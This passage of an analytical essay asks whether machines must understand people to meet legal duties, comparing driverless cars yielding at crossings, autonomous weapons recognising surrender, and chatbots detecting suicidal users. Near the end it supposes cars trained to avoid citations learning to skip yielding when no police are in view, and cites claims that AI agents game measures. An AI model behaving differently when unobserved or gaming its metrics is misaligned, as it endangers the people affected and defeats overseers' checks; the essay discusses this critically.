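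If no inference can override a command, a driverless car can also get stuck. A bus may break down with its arm out, or an officer may drive away without releasing the waiting car. A human driver would eventually ask somebody or work out that the order had lapsed. A driverless car that could do neither would block the road, which the emergency services would not want either. Companies can let staff at a remote centre decide whether the car may go, but those staff can also misread a bus or an officer, and they see the scene only through the car's cameras. In the first question of its information request, NHTSA asked what part remote staff play around stopped school buses, and what criteria they or the software use to decide that a car may drive on.

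## What standard must a machine meet, and who answers when it misreads someone?

American regulators mostly deal with faults once the cars are on the road, whereas Britain plans to test vehicles beforehand. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so Parliament accepted that an authorised car will sometimes break the rules.

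A statement of safety principles will set the standard. The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft would require automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The department considers this standard higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

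The Law Commissions offered two alternatives: as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some critics thought the standard too low for machines that never tire, while others doubted that machines could reach it.

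### Careful and competent behaviour

The department described the standard through behaviours instead of a target number of collisions. Its summary of an earlier call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), covers 80 responses. The qualities respondents expected of a careful and competent driver included understanding hand signals, anticipating what other road users will do, and taking particular care around vulnerable people. None of the organisations that responded was a disability group, although disabled pedestrians are among the people on whom prediction models have been tested least.

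The seventh of the draft's ten principles is that vehicles should "interact safely with all road users", especially those most at risk in a collision. This includes "being considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

That wording doesn't mention hand signals or anticipation. A car could be considerate without reading anyone's intentions, by slowing down for everyone. Under the third principle, vehicles should predict hazards, but a person waiting quietly at the kerb is hardly a hazard. The eighth comes closest to requiring a car to read gestures, since it covers "instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials", which include an officer's raised hand but not a pedestrian's wave.

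The first principle may matter more to pedestrians. It calls for vehicles to follow both traffic law and the Highway Code, and it doesn't separate the Code's "should" rules from its "MUST" rules. A human driver commits no offence by ignoring the rule that drivers "should" give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing. But if officials apply the principle literally, they could refuse to authorise a car that habitually drives past waiting pedestrians. The literal reading isn't certain, because the explanatory text mentions only traffic laws, speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions.

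Some respondents argued that human and machine driving are hard to compare. Automated vehicles may vary less than people and so be consistently wrong in certain situations, and they may not detect when they have failed to interpret a scene. A human driver who can't tell what someone at the kerb wants to do usually knows it and slows down.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government had published no response by early December. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, told its members that the government will lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome.

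Until then, the standard has nothing to apply to. By June 2026 the transport secretary had listed no vehicles as automated under the older 2018 Act (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). Companies can instead seek permits for automated passenger services under regulations the government described in UK Parliament's *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme* (2026). The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes road danger and interaction with emergency services in the criteria for consenting to such services.

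### The draft United Nations regulation

The United Nations has written a similar standard. Its vehicle standards forum approved rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation, which share a technical foundation (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The UN Regulation requires, "as a general concept", safety at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver.

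Neither instrument sets a numerical standard for this. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's commentary on the draft global technical regulation, quotes requirements that an automated system not cause a collision and that it detect and respond to relevant objects and events. The manufacturer must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk.

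Manufacturers must also show that their vehicles comply with traffic rules, including the duties at crossings. A safety case for Munich would presumably have to cover people who recognisably want to cross, while one for Los Angeles could concentrate on people already in the crosswalk.

Manufacturers will have some freedom in deciding what a competent and careful driver would do. Under proposed official guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they would explain how they apply the concept. They could compare the vehicle with a modelled reference driver or a list of behaviours, and neither method would take priority.

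The choice between a reference driver and a list of behaviours matters a good deal for reading people. A reference driver is easy to model in an emergency. British respondents mentioned a reaction time of 1.6 seconds, which courts treat as reasonable for a person. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 22 metres in that time. But a reaction time only helps once there is something to react to, and it doesn't help determine whether a man looking at his phone wants to cross. A list of behaviours could include stopping for him.

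Excessive caution can also break the UN rules, which forbid unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April 2026 Britain proposed clearer guidance on this point (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under the proposal, normal interactions such as slowing for traffic lights would not count as disruption, even if other road users had to adjust their speed. By the same reasoning, a car could wait a few seconds for someone at a zebra crossing, but waiting indefinitely for a person who was only meeting a friend would be harder to defend.

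The UN Regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The global technical regulation would not change American law by itself, because each country decides whether to adopt it. The agenda for a UN working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 includes competent-and-careful assessments and interactions with other road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

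### Fewer injuries or fewer breaches

A regulator could judge a fleet of self-driving cars by how many people it injures, or by whether each car does what the law requires each time it meets someone.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers. The British consultation cites the company's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. The research found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and Waymo also claims 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. The insurance study used Waymo's data, but it is a partial check on the company because other people have an incentive to file claims whatever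 Waymo thinks of its own driving.

The American figures compare such fleets with human drivers in general, and the department concludes only that the fleets outperform the "average human driver". Its tenth draft principle requires any comparison to use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, and these figures don't meet that condition.

The figures also stop seven months before the software release that led to Waymo's school-bus recall. More recent figures might not have revealed the problem, because Waymo knew of no collisions connected with it, and a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds only safe miles to the record.

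The same can happen at a zebra crossing. Suppose three million people want to cross. Human drivers pass 14 per cent of them, the rate at the Munich zebra crossing in the interACT study, and the automated cars pass 10 per cent, like the imaginary detector in the earlier example. Suppose also that the automated cars, which never look away, are much better at avoiding a collision with someone they have misjudged:

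| | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People passed who wanted to cross | 420,000 | 300,000 |
| Injuries per person passed (invented) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Injuries | 42 | 3 |

The automated cars cause 93 per cent fewer injuries, which is close to Waymo's real figure for pedestrians, but they drive past 300,000 people who wanted to cross. Under German or Austrian law, each of these is a breach unless an attentive driver could not have recognised that the person wanted to cross. The lorry driver in Vienna had to pay 120 euros even though he hurt nobody.

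Crashes can also happen without a failure to give way at a crossing. Elaine Herzberg did not have priority where the Uber car killed her in Tempe, so her death would count as an injury but not as this kind of breach. Avoiding injuries depends largely on predicting paths and braking in time, while giving way depends on recognising what somebody wants before they move.

The department rejected a numerical safety target partly because Britain's early fleets will be too small to produce meaningful collision statistics. Failures to give way are much more frequent, so a regulator could measure them with far less driving. If a car failed to give way 14 per cent of the time, as the Munich drivers did, the chance that it would yield correctly to 20 people in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5 per cent. Twenty correct encounters in a row are therefore reasonable evidence that a car does better than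 those drivers. Equally strong evidence that a fleet injures people less often than human drivers, whose rate in the table is 14 per million people, would require about 214,000 encounters without an injury.

The 20 encounters would have to involve different people, crossings and weather, because 20 trials with the same tester stepping off the same kerb would show much less.

### How often human drivers fail to give way

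Defenders of automated cars can reply that human drivers often break these rules. The 14 per cent figure from Munich is based on only 71 vehicles, so the true rate there could plausibly be between 8 and 24 per cent.

The Munich figure doesn't show that today's driverless cars do better than human drivers. Waymo's cars stopped for Geoffrey Fowler far less often than the Munich drivers gave way, though many human drivers didn't stop at his crosswalk either. A fair comparison would count how often human and automated drivers give way at the same crossings over the same period.

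If the comparison did favour the machines, that would be a good reason to let them on the road, because each journey they took over from a human driver would leave fewer pedestrians waiting. A regulator that insisted on perfect compliance would keep the worse drivers on the road. The British definition of "legally" leaves room for this argument.

Matching the average driver would not excuse any particular breach, because neither the draft British standard nor the courts measure a driver against the average. Someone who regularly drives past people waiting to cross is not a careful driver.

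An average can also hide a high failure rate for one group. Suppose human drivers drive past 14 per cent of everyone who wants to cross, while an automated fleet drives past 5 per cent of people on foot and 60 per cent of wheelchair users. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, the fleet's overall rate is about 5.6 per cent, well under half the human rate, even though it drives past wheelchair users more than four times as often as human drivers do. The sixth draft principle, which tells vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group", would count against such a fleet, provided that somebody collected separate figures for wheelchair users.

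### Who answers for a misreading

When a human driver misjudges a pedestrian, the police can fine the driver. With a driverless car, responsibility moves to organisations, and countries divide it among them differently.

In Britain, the company that obtained a vehicle's authorisation, which the 2024 Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, will be responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. Where a vehicle has no responsible person on board, a licensed operator also has duties. The 2024 Act lets the government demand data, fine companies and withdraw authorisation. The regulator may use the safety principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident. If someone is injured, the 2018 Act makes the vehicle's insurer pay first, so a pedestrian doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the company at fault.

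German law divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the vehicle's keeper. The Road Traffic Act (StVG), amended in 2021 to allow driverless operation, requires driverless vehicles to be able to comply on their own with the traffic rules addressed to drivers. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration to the federal motor transport authority that its vehicle can do so. That declaration would be false if the car kept misreading people at zebra crossings.

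An injured pedestrian can claim from the keeper without proving fault, and may also claim from the manufacturer if the product was defective. A new European Union directive strengthens the claim against the manufacturer by treating software as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The United States relies more on enforcement after the event. NHTSA can press a company to recall a whole fleet, but only for a safety defect, and misjudging one pedestrian will rarely prove a defect. In some states, local police and school districts can cite individual offences, as they did with Waymo cars around school buses.

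California has filled part of the gap Fowler complained about. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has allowed police since July 2026 to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice gives the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the companies' permits, a record to act on, but it is not a fine.

If a pedestrian wants to cross but steps back unhurt because a driverless car keeps coming, nobody in any of these systems is fined as the Vienna lorry driver was, unless an officer sees the incident and local law allows a citation. Insurers have nothing to pay because there is no injury. A regulator may later notice a pattern and make the company correct the software. This is a weaker response to a single breach than a fine, but more useful for preventing repeat breaches, since a software update changes every car in the fleet,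 while a fine may change one driver's habits.

No one can be held responsible for a pattern of misread intentions unless someone notices it. Many respondents to the British call for evidence wanted companies to report near misses as well as collisions, and some doubted that a vehicle's systems would capture them all. Misread intentions are especially easy to miss. If a car wrongly classified someone as not wanting to cross, it would log an uneventful drive past a bystander.

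Regulators would therefore need human judgments from outside the company. They could take a random sample of recordings from zebra crossings and ask several people whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. The PIE dataset includes judgments of this kind for pedestrians filmed in Toronto. If the car had given way in all of 150 encounters where the observers agreed that the pedestrian wanted to cross, the regulator could be about 95 per cent confident that it fails to give way to fewer than one such pedestrian in 50.

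## Must a machine understand people to meet these duties?

A car could give way in all 150 of those encounters without understanding anything about people. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether that would matter. One view, which could be called the response view, is that these duties require only the right reaction to outward signs, so a machine that reacts correctly complies whatever goes on inside it. The understanding view is that a machine can't keep reacting correctly unless it understands why people behave as they do and what the rule is for, because the signs people give and the situations they give them in vary endlessly.

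### The case for judging only the response

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the fact that AI programs don't have intentions the way people do. Courts have faced similar problems with companies, for example. They either treat the actor as if it had a certain intention, or compare its conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, without considering its state of mind. Ayres and Balkin want courts to do the same with AI, and to hold the people who build and use the programs responsible. They argue that, in general, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using a machine instead of a person.

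The Vienna judge treated a human driver in much the same way. He asked what an attentive driver would have recognised, regardless of what the lorry driver believed.

Lawyers often judge the other person's intention by outward signs too. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) discusses the American case Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court decided the case on what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer. The buyer had to read those signs correctly but didn't have to know what the seller privately thought. The same is true of a driver at a German or Austrian crossing.

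In 2017, Henry Prakken, who studies artificial intelligence and law, reviewed the Dutch traffic rules to see what a self-driving car would need to obey them. Only one rule referred to the driver's state of mind, and its main purpose was to allow heavier penalties after serious accidents. He concluded that only the car's correct behavior matters in traffic law.

Prakken described three ways to make an autonomous car obey traffic law. Engineers can design the car so that it cannot break the rules, give it the rules to reason with, or train it on examples until it behaves lawfully. A trained model whose decisions can't be explained is a serious problem if it helps to decide court cases. Prakken thought this mattered less in a car, which has to act lawfully at the time and can keep a log for any later trial.

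Prakken did not think the task was easy. Some Dutch rules are vague, such as the duty to keep right as much as possible, and he thought it would be hard for a car to interpret gestures and eye contact. For the vague rules, he argued that a car doesn't need the full legal meaning of a term, only a policy that keeps it within the law, such as stopping for everyone who stands at a zebra crossing. He also gave an example of a cautious policy that went wrong. Google had limited its cars to 25 miles per hour on roads with a limit of 35, and Californian police stopped one for holding up traffic.

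### Vague edges and new situations

The understanding view draws on an older argument about what rules can settle in advance. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases, in which someone "must take the responsibility of deciding". He later called this the open texture of rules. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, he considered open texture an advantage because it lets people apply a rule sensibly to situations its drafters did not foresee.

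The phrase "recognisably wants to use" a crossing also has a core and a penumbra. A woman who walks up to the kerb, stops and looks at the traffic is in the core. The man with the phone was in the penumbra, at least until a judge decided his case.

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, replied that people rely on a rule's purpose even in easy cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked whether Hart's rule would keep out a working army truck that some residents wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who has dozed off upright while waiting for a late train at three in the morning, and a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake.

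A device that detected sleep would report the passenger and ignore the man with the blanket. Anyone who understands the purpose of the law would do the opposite, identifying the man with the blanket by what he evidently intended to do.

A similar case could arise at a crossing when a carer turns round to ease a wheelchair backwards down the kerb. The carer is facing away from the road, like the woman in the Styrian case, but is already starting to cross. A driver who has never seen this done will probably understand it at once, because they know that wheels catch on kerbs, but a model trained on people who walk forwards might fail to recognise it.

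*Metis AI* (2026) extends the argument with the work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that a rule doesn't determine its own application. What counts as following it in a new case depends on the continuing practice of the people who share it. The net.wars column *The railway and the balloon* (2026) cites a related argument by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt that law is flexible on purpose and that people must be able to contest it, because otherwise it is just administration. The column adds that computers always have hard boundaries underneath, however fuzzy their logic.

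A car that stops whenever the probability that a pedestrian intends to cross exceeds 2 per cent draws a hard line between stopping and driving on, but a human driver also has to do one or the other. The law stays flexible because a judge can decide afterwards whether the choice was right. A pedestrian can contest what a car did just as well as what a driver did, provided that somebody keeps the recording.

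Developers can also narrow the penumbra. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) points out that in Hart's system precedents show how to resolve later disputes about the same question. The Vienna judgment did this for pedestrians who stop at the kerb and look at a phone. A developer can write that answer into a car's software. If a community's practice fixes what "recognisably" means, a developer can ask members of that community, as the PIE researchers did with their clips from Toronto. Their observers agreed closely, so most pedestrians in the clips were probably in the core. Neither method covers a situation that nobody has yet judged or filmed.

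Part of the understanding view is therefore a testable prediction that machines will fail in unfamiliar situations. Some failures on the road fit this prediction. The Waymo that set off again after losing sight of a police officer had recognised the officer's gesture but not its purpose. But if a car handled the carer on the kerb and other surprises as well as an attentive driver does, a court applying the objective standard would have no reason to require more.

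The prediction also affects how much testing a machine needs. A British driving examiner watches a learner for about 40 minutes and can then pass them to drive in thousands of situations the test did not cover. This is reasonable because the examiner can assume the learner has lived among people and knows how they behave. Nobody can assume this about a machine, so the same number of correct encounters is weaker evidence of a machine's competence than of a person's.

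The understanding view also concerns motive. Hart distinguished people who take the internal point of view, accepting a rule as a standard for their own conduct, from people who obey only to avoid a penalty. The difference is irrelevant to a court judging a single crossing, since a driver who stops only for fear of a fine has still stopped. But *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that AI systems may need something like the internal point of view, because they might learn to follow the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says this point of view would be hard to achieve in AI agents, partly because they tend to find ways to score well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure.

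If a company trained its cars to avoid citations, they could learn to drive past pedestrians without yielding when no police car was in view, and still have a clean record. A supporter of the response view can reply that such cars don't respond correctly and should be tested when they can't tell that anyone is checking.

*Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, argues that handing such tasks to machines, including driverless cars, is a failure in the relationship between people, even when the decision was reasonable. This objection would remain even if the machines read people perfectly. The article proposes making those responsible pay for any harm, whether or not they were careless. Its argument is about who should pay, and it doesn't show that the car failed to give way.

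### A soldier who surrenders

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids attacks on a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided that the person stops fighting and doesn't try to escape. It protects people whom an attacker has recognised as having surrendered and those who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as having done so. This standard is objective, like that of the German and Austrian rules on crossings, so an attacker who fails to notice a white flag that any attentive soldier would have seen has no excuse. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the British non-profit organisation Article 36, explains that attackers must also do "everything feasible" to verify that the law does not protect their target.

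*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) examined whether autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, could meet this duty. Sparrow, a philosopher, saw no reason in principle why a machine could not recognise surrender if people can, but he doubted that it would be easy.

The signs of surrender depend on who is surrendering. A tank crew typically turns the gun turret to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew goes on deck. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed signal. Because opposing forces may also have different conventions, Sparrow argued that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and to make that intention so obvious that the enemy could not reasonably miss it.

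In 2015 Sparrow expected this to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Part of that forecast now looks too pessimistic, because software can locate a person's joints in ordinary video, and two raised arms should be among the easier poses to recognise. Smoke, darkness and distance still make poses harder to recognise.

Deception makes the problem harder for machines. The laws of war prohibit feigned surrender because soldiers who have suffered from it will stop trusting real surrenders. If a weapon always held its fire when people raised their hands, enemy soldiers could raise theirs when it arrived and pick up their rifles when it left. The weapon would then have to determine whether their next surrender was real. Pedestrians have little reason to pretend that they want to cross, so models that predict crossing have not been trained to detect deception.

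Sparrow suggested that a weapon might have to recognise surrender as often as soldiers actually do, as often as soldiers would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost without fail. The corresponding standards for cars would be the average driver, the careful and competent driver, and something stricter than any traffic regulator described here has proposed. Sparrow did not choose between his three standards. He thought that people who want to reduce the total harm of war should accept the performance of real soldiers, while people who think we owe something to each surrendered soldier should demand at least reasonable effort.

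The replies mostly compare machines with real soldiers. Sparrow credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin with an eloquent defence of this comparison. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) argues that it is ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties and less unnecessary suffering than human soldiers. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) addresses the objection that machines can't recognise the subtle cues that someone is trying to surrender, and presents modern systems, despite their limitations, as a step towards less brutal war. Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, also compares how well weapons and soldiers can comply with the law.

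These replies are strong against anyone who would accept more deaths to have humans decide when to fire, but they don't settle whether a weapon would comply with Article 41. A weapon could kill fewer people than soldiers do because it aims better, and still shoot everyone who tries to surrender to it. Similarly, Waymo's injury figures don't show how often its cars give way.

Sparrow also considered ways round the problem. A weapon could require a person's approval before each attack, but it would be useless without a radio link or when events moved too fast. An army could limit the weapon to attacking units that are firing, but the enemy would soon learn to stop firing when it came near. Soldiers could carry a radio beacon that signals surrender, but that would solve the problem only if armies treated everyone without an active beacon as still fighting, which would be disastrous for soldiers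 who had lost theirs. Asking pedestrians to carry a transmitter that signals to cars that they want to cross would have the same flaw.

Sparrow preferred to confine autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is easy to recognise or rarely arises, such as submarine warfare. Companies similarly keep driverless cars off certain roads.

How long the weapon operates on its own matters too. According to Sparrow, a heavy torpedo may travel for up to 40 minutes before it hits. If the ship surrenders in that time, its sinking is a tragedy, but the person who fired has done nothing wrong, because the ship was a legitimate target at launch. Sparrow describes such a weapon as being on a tight leash. A weapon on a long leash searches a wide area and picks its own targets, so no human has checked whether a particular target has surrendered. He suggests using such a weapon may breach the duty to take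 precautions and come close to ordering that nobody be spared.

A driverless car always has to act without close human control, because nobody can check the crossings before it sets out. It must judge pedestrians' intentions well enough on its own, unless it stops and calls for help.

A weapon that recognised surrender perfectly still could not take anyone prisoner. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into the attempt, the processing and the completed surrender. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones and followed them into captivity, but people were flying those drones.

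### A chatbot user who may be suicidal

New York and California require operators of companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to provide company or an emotional relationship, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires the protocol to include reasonable efforts to detect and address those thoughts, and a referral to a crisis service. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, including a referral to a crisis service if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm".

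Both legislatures chose a trigger like the one in Article 41, since the duty depends on what the person expresses. California's wording omits "clearly", so a hint might be enough.

The duty also differs from the one at a crossing. The Vienna lorry driver broke the law by failing one person once, but a chatbot operator must have a protocol, so missing a single message isn't necessarily a breach if the protocol was adequate. Gervais and Nay discuss Garcia v. Character.AI, a wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company, and observe that courts have begun to analyse such systems in terms of product design and foreseeable use. That approach fits the response view, because a court can decide whether a design was reasonable without deciding whether the chatbot understood anything.

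Tests in 2025 found that chatbots handled clear cases much better than intermediate ones. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, Ryan McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians grade 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be. They put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions and never directly answered the very-high-risk ones, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish the levels in between.

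Indirect signs are harder still. Jared Moore and colleagues tested chatbots the same year for *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. In one prompt, a person mentioned losing their job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, and some chatbots named bridges. The person didn't express a wish to die, but a therapist would notice the connection between the two remarks. As with Fuller's man with the blanket, the meaning of the sign depends on what the person may be about to do.

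OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated version of its GPT-5 model responded as intended in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. Newer models may do better. Clinicians who rated the company's models agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Agreement among the observers in Toronto was measured differently, but the comparison suggests that experts disagree more about what makes a good reply to a distressed person than ordinary people do about whether a pedestrian wants to cross.

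OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of these people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would catch 1,425 of the 1,500 people at risk and flag 49,925 others, so only about one flagged person in 36 would have shown such signs. That many false alarms would be acceptable if the response were a kind message and a telephone number, but intolerable if it were a visit from the police.

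Even a mild default can backfire, because someone who receives a hotline number every time they mention feeling low may stop mentioning it, and the chatbot then loses the signs it depends on.

A chatbot can also ask the person directly, which neither a car nor most weapons can do. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no study in which asking people about suicide significantly increased suicidal thoughts, though many people fear that it will. The person may still lie, as people determined to hide their intention often do.

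### What carries over from the road

| | Pedestrian at a crossing | Soldier who surrenders | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|
| How visible are the signs? | Position, movement and gaze, usually for a few seconds | Conventional signals that vary by type of unit | Words only, sometimes spread over weeks |
| Do people fake them? | Rarely | Sometimes, to escape or to ambush | People more often hide them |
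| How cheap is the cautious default? | A few seconds, more in a crowd | A missed attack, and possibly the lives of other soldiers | Cheap if it is only a referral |
| How quickly does an error show? | At once to the pedestrian, often never to the company | At once if a spared soldier fires; perhaps never if the weapon kills someone who had surrendered | Late or never |
| Can the machine ask? | Only by slowing down and watching | Seldom | Yes, in words |

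The objective standard carries over to all three settings. In each, the duty depends on what the person showed, so a machine can comply without knowing the person's hidden intentions, and a court can judge whether it complied without deciding whether machines have minds.

When it is unclear whether a person means it, the default rule is to assume at first that they do. This works well for chatbots as long as the response stays mild, but badly for weapons, because any enemy who learns the rule can exploit it. A few pedestrians may also exploit cautious self-driving cars, but they gain only a few seconds. However, a weapon with no crew risks less by waiting than a soldier under fire does, so it could hold its fire for longer while checking whether a surrender is real.

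Slowing down to find out what someone intends carries over best to chatbots, whose makers can have them ask a question instead. A weapon that loiters overhead could sometimes do something similar by circling again, but a torpedo can't.

The measured skill of pedestrian models hardly carries over to weapons or chatbots. Those models learn from walking, stopping and looking, none of which appears in a text conversation, and nobody in the training clips was trying to deceive the car. A regulator therefore could not judge a weapon or a chatbot from evidence that a car recognises 99 per cent of people who want to cross, and each would need its own tests.

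Missed cases are hard to count for chatbots and weapons too. From July 2027, Californian chatbot operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A chatbot that fails to recognize a suicidal user issues no referral, so the count doesn't include the error, much as a car's log doesn't show that the car misread a pedestrian. Regulators could have clinicians review a random sample of conversations, though these are far more private than recordings of a street. On a battlefield, the only recording may be in the weapon, which may be destroyed.
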